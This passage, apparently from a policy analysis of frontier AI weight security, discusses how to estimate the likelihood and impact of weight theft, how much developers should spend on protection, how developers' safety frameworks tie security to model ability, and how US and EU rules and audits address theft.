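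Some of the scores also depend on who is attacking. Opportunity scored zero because few attackers have the necessary resources, but a state does. An analyst who changes that score to 9, and also treats weaknesses as easy for the agency to find (7) and exploit (5), gets an average of 5.6, which is still medium. The developer can't see whether the agency already knows about a hidden flaw, but if the analyst guesses that it may and raises that score from 1 to 4, the average reaches 6.0 and the likelihood becomes high.

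OWASP advises analysts to score the worst-case group of attackers and lets them give some factors more weight. With the original scores, doubling the weight of the agency's skill and motive raises its average only to 4.8. The problem is that averaging lets a low score on one factor offset a high score on another, even when the high score makes the low one irrelevant. The labels also have no time period, so "medium" could mean a 2% chance per year or a 30% chance.

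OWASP designed the method to help teams decide which flaws in a piece of software to fix first, and it is more useful for that. A team that scores 50 flaws in the same way may get a sensible order even if each score is rough. The team can do this in an afternoon, without specialist help.

### Asking experts for a probability

RAND's feasibility scores don't give the chance of a theft within a stated period, because they leave out how often attackers will try. A developer could ask experts to estimate that chance. In a careful exercise, each expert first writes down an estimate privately, so that nobody just follows the most senior person. The experts then compare their reasons and revise their estimates.

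This method can use evidence that never becomes public, such as secret cases and a company's own near misses. It produces a probability that managers can compare with other risks and update when something changes. It takes much longer than scoring, and people with relevant secret knowledge may not be free to explain their estimates.

Combining the estimates is difficult when experts disagree widely. If five experts put the yearly chance of theft at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%, the mean is 11.6% and the median is 5%. The median is better if the fifth expert is wrong, but the 40% estimate barely affects it, which would be a problem if that expert knew of a real operation to steal weights. The developer learns more from the range of estimates and the experts' reasons for them than from any average.

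Checking the experts' accuracy is harder still. A forecast of 5% a year could go untested for decades, and an undetected theft would make a bad forecast look good. Developers can partly address this by also asking the experts to predict results that will soon be known, such as whether hired testers will reach a copy of the weights within a month, and then relying more on those who do well. But skill at predicting test results may not carry over to predicting what a foreign government will do.

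### Designing for a stated attacker

Instead of estimating how often attackers will try, a developer can also specify an attacker that its defences should stop, as RAND's security levels do. A good description covers the attacker's skills, budget, time, and starting access. Testers can then imitate that attacker, for example a criminal syndicate with six months and the login of one ordinary employee.

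The main advantage is that the developer can test the result. Test results have the same statistical problem as the theft record, but the developer can reduce it by running more tests. If ten independent attempts by suitable testers all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26%, using the same 95% standard. After 30 failures, the upper bound is about 10%. The tests have to be different enough to count as independent, and the testers have to be as good as the attacker they represent. A successful attempt is more useful than a failed one because it identifies a weakness the developer can repair.

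Naming the attackers that the defences are meant to stop also makes their limits clearer than a rating of "medium" does. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, for example, specifies which attackers it excludes.

The developer still has to choose which attacker to prepare for. A developer that prepares for criminals but not for states has judged that stopping states is impossible or not worthwhile for now. That judgement is partly about likelihood, even if nobody writes down a number. The developer is also tempted to choose the strongest attacker it can already stop. Choosing too strong an attacker is harmful too, because the developer might slow its research for years to prevent a theft that nobody was going to attempt.

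Designing against a stated attacker is the best of these methods for weight security, because it depends least on guesses about other people's plans. Expert estimates are more useful for choosing that attacker. OWASP scores are best kept for ordinary software flaws.

### Deciding how much to spend

A finance director might object that a company can't set a security budget without knowing the probability of theft. Money spent on guards and isolated servers can't be spent on research, and a goal like "stop a criminal syndicate" isn't enough to judge whether the cost is reasonable. Gordon and Loeb's model of security spending, for example, uses both the chance of an attack and the chance that it succeeds.

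The objection is right that every budget implies some view of the likelihood. However, the company often needs to know only whether the likelihood is above a certain threshold. A security measure pays for itself if the yearly rate of theft without it is higher than

break-even rate = yearly cost ÷ (share of thefts prevented × loss from a theft)

Suppose a measure costs $20 million a year and would prevent half of all thefts, and a theft would cost $5 billion. The measure breaks even if the chance of a theft is 0.8% a year. The five experts in the earlier example gave estimates from 1% to 40%, all above that rate, so the company should buy the measure whichever expert is right.

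If a theft would cost $500 million, the break-even rate is 8%. The experts' disagreement then matters, because three of them would reject the measure and two would buy it. The company could pay for more security tests before deciding, look for a cheaper way to stop the same attacker, or start with measures that are worthwhile even on the lowest estimate. Inventing a precise probability would hide the uncertainty from the people making the decision.

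The size of the loss can matter more than the likelihood. For a company that counts only its own $500 million loss, the same measure breaks even at a theft rate of 8% a year. If the theft would do $50 billion of harm to the company and everyone else combined, counting all of that harm lowers the break-even rate to 0.08%.

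## Impact: what can be limited before and after a theft

Arnold treats impact as partly within an organisation's control, which is reasonable for a business that suffers most of the harm from a breach and can repair it afterwards. That view fits model weights less well, because the developer can't take back a stolen copy and much of the harm falls on people who have never dealt with the company.

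### Backups, passwords, emergency plans and insurance

Most companies prepare for a breach with the same few measures, and these do much less for stolen weights than for a stolen database.

| Measure | Use to a furniture retailer | Use after a theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | Restore records that an attacker has deleted or locked | None, because the developer still has its weights |
| New passwords and keys | Make stolen logins useless | Stop the thief coming back, but the stolen copy needs no login |
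| Incident response | Closes the way in and warns customers | Can stop a transfer that is still running and warn people who may need to defend themselves |
| Insurance | Pays for lawyers, investigators and lost income | Pays part of the developer's loss, and other people's only if they have a valid claim |

A developer needs backups in case someone deletes the weights or a storage system fails. But each backup is another copy to guard.

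Incident response is the most useful of the four because it can begin while the theft is still under way. Experts at Gekker and colleagues' workshop ranked incident response plans third among all the proposals for cost-effectiveness. A plan for stolen weights has to cover questions that a retailer's plan doesn't, such as how people could misuse the model, which government agencies to call, and whose defences need strengthening first.

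Insurance only shifts some of the financial loss from the developer to the insurer. If a policy pays $300 million towards a $2 billion loss, the developer recovers that amount, but a hospital that someone attacks with the stolen model is no safer. An insurer may require better security before it sells the policy, but that reduces the likelihood of a theft, not its impact.

### The developer's loss and other people's

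FAIR's six kinds of loss give a rough picture of what a theft would cost the developer. The service keeps running, so productivity hardly suffers, and nothing needs to be replaced. The developer pays for investigators and lawyers and may also pay fines. Its largest losses would probably be in competitive advantage, if the thief is a rival or sells the weights to one, and in reputation, if the theft becomes known.

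Outsiders face different harms, including misuse of the model without safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Someone who steals the weights can avoid or remove these safeguards.

Another harm is the loss of a national lead. If a government relies on its own companies being ahead, a theft by a rival state removes some of that advantage. The rival state would consider this a gain, so it is a harm only from the first government's point of view. People on neither side might still be worse off if both governments then felt they had less time to be careful.

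A stolen model can also speed up the thief's own AI development. Axios reports that Anthropic uses Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. A rival with the weights could use them for the same work.

The theft that a developer has the most commercial reason to prevent is not always the one that would do the most harm. A rival that secretly used stolen weights to sell a cheaper service would cost the developer a lot of money, while the public might lose little and even benefit from the lower prices. An intelligence service that used the same weights for secret hacking might cause the developer no measurable loss while harming the people it hacked.

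### Would a company spend too little?

The model of security spending by Gordon and Loeb can show how large the shortfall might be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of theft is 5% a year and that extra spending of *z* million dollars a year lowers it to

chance of theft = 5% ÷ (1 + z ÷ 20)

A theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $18 billion. The best budget minimizes the sum of spending and expected loss, so it depends on whose loss is counted.

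| | Developer counts only its own $2 billion | Developer counts all $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Best spending per year | $25 million | $121 million |
| Chance of theft per year | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Expected harm to everyone per year | $447 million | $141 million |

Moving from the smaller budget to the larger one costs about $97 million and prevents about $306 million of expected harm. The extra spending is worthwhile for the world but not for the company, which receives only a tenth of the benefit, or $31 million. Gekker and colleagues address this problem by calling for public investment in security measures that companies "cannot justify commercially".

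The $2 billion figure for the developer's loss may be far too low, because frontier weights are among the most valuable things their developers own. If a theft would cost the developer $20 billion and outsiders still $18 billion, the developer, considering only its own loss, would choose to spend $121 million on security. That is about 70% of the ideal $175 million, compared with 20% under the $2 billion figure. Underspending depends on the ratio between the two losses, so harm to outsiders can be enormous without causing much of it, provided the developer also has an enormous amount to lose.

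Reputation also gives developers a reason to protect their weights. A developer that sells to banks and governments could lose those customers after a theft, and may find it harder to hire. But this incentive depends on people finding out, and a state that steals weights has good reason to keep the theft secret. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, even if the theft leads to a catastrophe that costs a trillion dollars.

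Companies also consider losses to outsiders. Anthropic's security drive and OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning were both expensive. OpenAI paused after a public embarrassment, though, so it is hard to separate its concern for outsiders from concern for its reputation.

Developers seem likely to underspend on security, but how much depends on the thief. A developer has strong reasons of its own to stop a commercial rival from stealing its weights. Those reasons are weakest for secret theft by a state, which is also the most expensive kind to prevent.

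### Deciding what there is to steal

A developer has much more control over impact before a theft than after one. Before a theft, it has direct control, in the sense used for the other factors, because it decides which abilities to train, when to train them, and how well it must be able to protect the weights before training starts. If a company postpones a model with dangerous biology skills until its storage systems are ready, a thief who breaks in meanwhile gets a less dangerous model.

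A developer that waits may fall behind its competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives this as the reason for a major change to the company's earlier commitment, which was to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe. The argument has some force, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep going, and any of its competitors could use it too.

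In the policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two cases. First, if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Second, it will delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it can't yet match them. Neither promise covers a close race among companies with mediocre security, which is probably the most likely case.

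### How three developers tie security to ability

Many developers publish a framework that names dangerous abilities and describes the protection each requires. The three frameworks below differ in how close they have come to a specific level of security.

| Ability of the model | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps less skilled people with biological or chemical weapons | SL2+ | Own plan: at least ASL-3. For the industry: precautions against opportunistic theft | Security controls at "High" |
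| Stands in for rare experts in designing new weapons of this kind | No separate level | Own plan: at least ASL-3. For the industry: roughly SL4 | No separate category |
| Greatly helps with cyberattacks | SL2+ | No separate threshold | Security controls at "High" |
| Manipulates people on a large scale | SL2+ (exploratory) | No separate threshold | Not among its three main categories |
| Substantially speeds up AI research | SL3 | For the industry: roughly SL4 once the pace doubles | Security controls at "High" |
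| Fully automates AI research | SL4 | Own plan: research into much stronger security. For the industry: roughly SL4 | Security controls at "High" |

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, adopts the goals of RAND's security levels but not RAND's lists of measures. Google added SL2+, which extends SL2 with protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, for instance through a dedicated insider risk team and a round-the-clock search for intruders. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this version raised the standard for misuse risks.

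Google recommends these levels to the whole field but can accept a lower one for itself if its security at least matches what others apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most on automated research. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer be able to argue strongly that theft of its weights wouldn't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, even if the thieves were backed by a top-tier state. It thinks this would probably take something like SL4. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research but doesn't promise to reach that level.

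A model crosses this threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in pace, or is expected to, for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. If the security reviews that put the company at or just below SL3 are right, it is now at least one full level below what it recommends for the industry.

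OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability, and during development as well for one with "Critical" capability. The latest published version, from April 2025, doesn't yet specify the response to Critical capability, as the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out. That gap became urgent in August 2026, when OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is now rewriting the framework and introducing security safeguards earlier in development.

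Timing matters more for theft than for misuse by customers, who can't misuse a model before its release. A thief can take the weights as soon as they exist, and sometimes a nearly finished checkpoint before that, so a requirement that isn't due until just before release comes too late. Google's formal assessment is due before a model's first external deployment, although the company also sets earlier alert thresholds to warn it that a model is getting close. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A rule of that kind could require strong security before the dangerous weights exist.

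Outside assessors have found such frameworks vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The scores predate Google's and Anthropic's current frameworks, and they measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do.

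### Why different dangers get different levels

The reasons Google gives for each of its recommendations depend as much on what would happen after a theft as on how dangerous the ability is.

For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google accepts that a theft or leak could be highly damaging, since defences against some of these weapons are hard to build. It still recommends only SL2+, because the people such a model would help most have modest resources and Google thinks they are unlikely to be able to steal it. This assumes that the thief and the user are the same. A criminal syndicate or a state could steal the weights and sell or publish them, and weaker groups would then get them without having to steal them.

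For hacking, Google says that well-resourced states might well want the model. It recommends SL2+ anyway, reasoning that defenders could respond to a theft with automated defence and society could adapt. The benefits of stricter security, in its view, would therefore probably not justify the harm to innovation. SL2+ isn't meant to stop states, the likeliest thieves, so the recommendation relies on everyone else repairing their systems in time. For manipulation, Google argues that the harm would build up slowly and that society has ways to resist it.

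Models that can do AI research get stricter protection because a thief could use them to build more powerful ones. Google recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress. It doesn't recommend a higher level because it expects the acceleration to come from many models working together with a company's own tools and procedures, so the weights alone would be worth less to a thief. Google recommends SL4, despite the cost, for a model that could replace whole research teams, because a thief with enough computing power might soon use it to reach abilities far beyond all the others in the framework.

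Anthropic used similar reasoning in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 standard. It argued that the main danger from weapons-related models comes from large numbers of people using them without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats a model's refusals) is more likely to cause this than theft is. This is probably right if thieves keep the weights to themselves, but a thief who posted them online would also give large numbers of people a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not patch those copies.

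### What limits a thief

Someone who has stolen the weights still needs hardware to run them. Loading a 2-terabyte model takes at least ten chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each, or three if the model is compressed to a quarter of its size. Running it takes additional memory. Many criminal groups could buy or rent that much hardware, but they couldn't easily get enough to run thousands of agents for months. The shortage therefore limits the amount of misuse more than it prevents any one attack. Automating AI research takes far more hardware, so probably only states and large companies could use stolen weights for that.

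A thief also needs skilled staff to get the weights running, perhaps without the developer's own software, and to connect them to useful tools. Large AI companies have people who do this every day. A small group might struggle, though it could ask a free model for help. The developer doesn't control the thief's chips or staff, but governments and chip makers have more influence over the chips.

Early detection makes the other responses possible. A developer that discovers a theft within the first week can still warn the people its model would be most useful against, but after a year it is too late. Spending on monitoring is unusual in that it reduces the impact of a theft as well as its likelihood.

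How much a warning helps depends on the danger. Software companies can often repair a flaw within days of learning about it, and a developer can use its own copy of the model to look for the flaws the thief would find. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which AI gives defenders a possibly temporary advantage. It also lists underfunded maintenance and recovery among decades-old problems, so many organisations will install the repairs late or never. Biological defences take longer still, because vaccines can't be sent out like software updates.

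The speed of the defences affects how much harm a theft adds. Suppose freely available models will reach the stolen model's level in six months, and defenders start work today with or without the theft.

| Time defenders need | Exposed time without a theft | Exposed time with a theft today | Share caused by the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | 3 months | All of it |
| 24 months | 18 months | 24 months | A quarter |

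This complicates Google's argument about hacking. Fast defences make a theft less harmful overall, since it adds three months of exposure instead of six. But they also make secure weights more valuable in another sense, because keeping the model safe for a few months could prevent the harm completely, whereas with slow defences most of the exposure comes anyway.

### Marginal impact and free models

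The example counts only the exposure that the theft adds. The same idea applies to harm in general:

marginal impact = harm with the stolen model − harm with what the thief could get anyway

A thief could use open-weight models, or paid models through a false account, without stealing any weights. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, though the gap varies by task, as it did for Kimi 2.5.

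Suppose a criminal group would do $100 million of damage a month with a stolen model that is already on public sale, and $70 million a month with the best free model. These figures are invented. The marginal impact of the theft in the first month is the difference, $30 million. If free models catch up in equal steps over six months, the marginal impact falls by $5 million a month and reaches zero in the seventh, for a total of $105 million. An analyst who ignored the free models would estimate the harm over those six months at $600 million.

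A stolen model becomes less dangerous only as others become able to get the same ability without stealing it, so the developer's own next model doesn't reduce the danger. A thief can also make the stolen model become outdated more slowly by continuing to train it.

The best argument that people exaggerate the danger of theft is that if a free model is nearly as good, most misuse will happen whether or not anyone steals the weights. A developer that slows its research to protect them then benefits the public very little. Google accepts this argument and may lower its recommended security for a model that isn't meaningfully more capable than public ones with weaker protection.

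The argument is weaker for abilities that cause serious harm only above some threshold. A model that is slightly better at writing persuasive emails does slightly more harm, but one that can replace one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new biological weapon might do an enormous amount. A free model six months behind could be useless for that purpose. The gap between the stolen and free models on a general benchmark would look the same in both cases.

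Marginal reasoning also goes wrong when every developer uses it. If five developers have equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that the theft of its own model would add little risk, because a thief could steal from one of the other four. All five might then choose weak security and allow a theft they could have prevented. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall at all developers. Anthropic partly guards against this in its own decisions. It promises to say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. Any risk report in which marginal reasoning plays a major part also needs approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board.

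### Models that nobody outside can use

The comparison changes if the developer hasn't released the model. Suppose the same criminal group could use it to do $250 million of damage a month, and free models would need a year to match it.

| | Model on public sale | Unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly harm with the stolen model | $100 million | $250 million |
| Monthly harm with the best free model today | $70 million | $70 million |
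| Marginal impact in the first month | $30 million | $180 million |
| Time until free models catch up | 6 months | 12 months |
| Total marginal impact | $105 million | $1.17 billion |

The unreleased model does two and a half times as much damage a month, but its marginal impact is about 11 times as large because the lead is larger and lasts longer. Outside defenders are also worse prepared, because they can't use an unreleased model to search their own systems for flaws unless the developer gives them access, as Anthropic did for some organisations with Mythos Preview.

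It is hard to judge how far this applies to a real model. Axios reports that Anthropic saw a noticeable improvement from Model 2 on many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Anthropic also said it was less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer register increases in ability. If a developer can't measure how far its private model is ahead of free models, it can't calculate the marginal impact of losing it. The safer course is to guard such a model as if the lead were large, and to give defenders access to it before free models catch up.

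## Factors controlled by governments, suppliers and rival developers

Whether a risk factor is external depends on whose control is being considered. A developer can give defenders early access to a dangerous model but can't make them repair their systems, which only the systems' owners can do. A foreign intelligence service's orders are external to the developer but not to the government that gives them.

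The table applies the three grades of control to four kinds of actor.

| Factor | Developer | Cloud and chip suppliers | Governments | Rival developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset (the copies of the weights) | Direct: decides how many exist and where they go | Influence: cloud providers run many of the machines that hold them | Influence: can set rules for storing them | External: have no say over another company's files |
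| Vulnerability | Direct over its own systems, influence over suppliers' products | Direct over known flaws in their own products | Influence: can set standards and inspect | Influence: can share or withhold warnings about attacks |
| Threat | Influence: chooses how valuable a model to train and which tools to sell | Influence: can refuse service to known attackers | Direct over their own spies, influence over others through arrests and sanctions | Direct over whether they steal, influence over others through the models they release |
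| Likelihood | Influence: sets its defences and the size of the prize | Influence: better products make attacks harder | Influence: can deter attackers and require better defences | Influence: an easier target elsewhere may draw attackers away |
| Impact | Direct over which abilities it trains, influence after a theft | Influence: can refuse to sell or rent hardware to a thief | Influence: can restrict chip exports and help defenders | Influence: an equally capable free model leaves a theft little to add |

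Only one entry is external, partly because "influence" covers any effect, however small. The threat row differs most from Arnold's account. A developer has to plan around a spy agency's interest in its weights, but the government that controls the agency could call off an attempt to steal them at any time.

### What governments can do about thieves

A government can warn a developer about an attack that the developer would not have anticipated, though there is little public evidence of how often this happens. Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors had gained access to Mythos Preview, so outside information can help even a company with its own monitoring. Nobody has said that the tip came from a government.

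Companies and government agencies also need a legal way to share warnings. In June 2026 Cybersecurity Dive described a draft House bill that would renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which allows US companies and agencies to exchange threat intelligence. The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine the security measures that protect model weights.

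Counter-espionage is even harder to judge, because agencies seldom announce the plots they stop. Prosecutions are public, but the main example isn't encouraging. Linwei Ding received less than a year in prison for stealing Google's trade secrets, and the US did not sanction entities linked to him until almost three years after he downloaded the files. It is unknown whether these penalties deterred anyone else.

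Export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to certain countries, which limits what a thief there can do with stolen weights. Suppose a model needs ten chips per copy and controls cut a thief's supply from 10,000 chips to 1,000. The thief can then run 100 copies instead of 1,000. That is a large reduction for a thief trying to automate AI research, but 100 copies may be enough for a hacking campaign.

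Smuggling weakens export controls. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December about chips allegedly diverted to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang denied knowing of any diversion. It is also much harder to stop a thief from getting ten chips than 10,000.

Export controls could reduce the harm from a theft but make an attempt more likely by strengthening the intent to steal. Training a frontier model takes far more hardware than running one, so a country that can't get enough chips to train its own has more to gain from stealing someone else's. This isn't a decisive argument against the controls, but a government that tightens them has a reason to also help developers protect their weights.

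### One weak developer

A developer's own defences may do little to protect the public if a rival has a comparable model and guards it badly. Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and an attempt to steal the weights has a 10% chance of success at each of four developers and a 30% chance at the fifth. The table shows the chance that the attacker gets at least one model, assuming independent attempts.

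| | At the start | The four stronger developers improve to 2% | The weakest improves to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker picks the weakest developer | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Attacker tries all five | 54% | 35% | 41% |

If the attacker picks the easiest of five companies to steal from, the other four can spend heavily on security without making the public safer, because the fifth is still exposed. They still protect their own business, since each has a good chance of not being the victim. If the attacker tries all five, improvements at the four companies together help more than an improvement at the fifth alone, but the fifth company's improvement still helps most per company.

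The example depends on the models being comparable. If one developer is a year ahead, a thief who wants the best model can't get it from anyone else, and that developer's security matters a great deal whatever the others do. With several companies near the frontier, the actual situation is probably between these two cases.

A company that delays a model to improve its security may lose customers to one that doesn't, and it can't be sure that the delay will make anyone safer. The main case for common standards is that if every company has to meet the same minimum, none is put at a disadvantage by meeting it. Common standards would also reduce the tendency to underspend on preventing harm to outsiders. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups urged Senate leaders to let the government set binding standards for advanced AI and to make independent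 audits mandatory. They argued that when openness is voluntary, the companies decide how far it goes.

A US standard wouldn't bind a developer in China. This would matter more if a Chinese company caught up and kept its weights private, but for now the best Chinese models are some months behind and free to download.

### Lessons from nuclear plants, chemicals and health care

Other industries have also faced weak links and accidents that mostly hurt outsiders. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examines US security rules in nuclear power, chemicals, health care, electricity, payment cards and government contracting. It describes why each set of rules began, who runs it and how it gets companies to comply. The study gives the number of sets as seven but lists eight.

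They also held 17 interviews between January and March 2025 with people from the federal government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They asked which protections AI developers find hardest to put in place and where the government could help. Few of the interviewees worked at AI developers at the time, and some federal experts were reluctant to talk during the change of administration.

The study found that four elements are critical. The examples show what happened when one of them was weak or missing.

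| Element | What it includes | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and institutional capacity | Legal authority, money and expert staff | The electricity industry's standards body couldn't compel companies to comply until Congress gave it that power in 2005 |
| Security requirements | Clear standards for what companies must protect and how | The government didn't update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than ten years |
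| Compliance verification | Audits, inspections, reports and tests | Health organisations mostly assessed themselves, and later audits found that many lacked basic safeguards |
| Enforcement | Fines, loss of contracts and public disclosure | The law behind the chemical rules expired in 2023, so the agency in charge can no longer enforce them |

The findings on verification are the most relevant to AI developers because they still do much of their own security checking. The US defence department once let its contractors certify their own cybersecurity. When auditors examined a sample of contractors in 2019, they found that some did not use multifactor authentication, which RAND's framework for securing model weights includes even at its lowest level. Many defence contractors now need an outside assessment to qualify for contracts.

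Outside checks can also be unreliable. Researchers who tested the scanners used to certify companies that handle payment cards found that some scanners missed known flaws, and that companies with serious weaknesses had been certified.

Frontier AI should be easier to regulate than health privacy in one respect, because a regulator would have perhaps a dozen companies to inspect. US health privacy rules cover more than a million organisations, and the office that enforces them was at one point down to 60 investigators. However, each AI company would be far more complicated to inspect than a medical practice.

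Mitch and colleagues also compare two ways of writing requirements. A prescriptive rule specifies the measure, such as approval by two people before anyone can copy the weights. It is easy to check, but companies may comply without thinking about its purpose. An outcome-based rule specifies the result, such as stopping a criminal syndicate, and lets the company choose how to achieve it. It suits a field that changes quickly, but a regulator needs expertise to judge whether the company's plan is adequate. A sensible standard for weights would prescribe the few measures that nearly every expert agrees on and set outcomes for the rest.

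The study couldn't conclude which approach protects best because so little public data exists on how secure the regulated companies became. It is better evidence about what makes companies follow rules than about whether following them prevents theft. Mitch and colleagues still rate government-enforced standards highest for the security they would achieve and worst for the burden on industry, and self-regulation lowest for security and best for burden, but they base these ratings on judgement rather than measurement.

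### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its main security duty covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

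The law requires a company to follow its own framework but sets no minimum level of protection. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. Making voluntary promises legally binding is useful, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

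California's SB 53 imposes only a narrow duty to report thefts of model weights. Unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, counts in itself as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer must then tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Harm from a catastrophe counts separately, for instance if a model carries out a cyberattack on its own that does more than $1 billion of damage. If an intelligence service copied the weights and used them quietly, the developer would probably have nothing to report, so the law will do little to fill the gaps in the public record of thefts.

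The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice or show in another way that they meet the requirements. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement, when the European Commission could begin to demand information, access to models or recalls.

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has each company state a "Security Goal", which names the kinds of attacker its defences should stop. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the right measures depend on that goal but include protecting unreleased weights, preventing unauthorised access to networks and guarding against insiders. Because each company states its own goal, it may be tempted to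 name an attacker it can already stop.

The EU code is stricter than SB 53 about reporting. Companies that sign it must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A theft of frontier weights would almost certainly count as such a breach, even if nobody was hurt.

### What the bills in Congress would add

Three major frontier AI bills were pending in Congress in early December 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the House in July, has the most specific provisions on model weights.

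That version copies much of SB 53 but would treat any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, whereas SB 53 requires that someone be hurt. It would require the Commerce Department to write minimum requirements for companies' frameworks within 180 days, including for the security of weights that aren't public. Large developers would need an independent audit every year of whether they follow their frameworks. The largest would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess whether their protection is good enough.

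The bill defines "good enough" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Applying this definition to theft requires estimating how likely theft is, which nobody can currently do well.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three bills, because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

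The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards before the companies used them, even internally. The bill would also bring civil penalties and emergency powers, and let states pass stronger laws, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. Evaluators inside a company would be well placed to notice poor protection of its weights, provided the standards cover weight security. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, when today's models will be out of date.

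Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Like other requirements tied to release, it would come too late to prevent an earlier theft, and it wouldn't apply to a model the company never intends to release.

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and bills that haven't passed by then lapse. Their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

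### Why auditors need to get inside

Someone would need to check compliance with any of these rules, and outsiders can learn only a limited amount from published policies. For example, the reviewers who produced the disputed December ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly had no access to Anthropic's internal systems.

Suppose a developer claims that nobody can copy its weights without a second person's approval. A policy document shows that the rule exists, but to find out whether it works, an auditor needs a list of every system that can read the weights, records of who has used them, and permission to try to copy the weights without approval. The developer can't make any of this public, because it would also help a thief.

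*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts examine such material in confidence and publish their conclusions, much as financial auditors do. It includes theft of a model among the risks an audit should cover. It also calls for auditors to examine the whole company, not just its products, since a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

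Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which grade audits by how much confidence they justify. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Level 2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more internal information and a wider view of the company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, but at level 4 auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

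Auditors can themselves become an insider risk, since one who knows where every copy of the weights is kept would be a valuable recruit for a spy agency. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. Auditors can also check who is able to copy the weights without having a copy themselves.

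Audits go out of date quickly. A company might pass one and then connect a badly configured storage system days later. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds. They also want new reviews after major changes and automatic monitoring between reviews.

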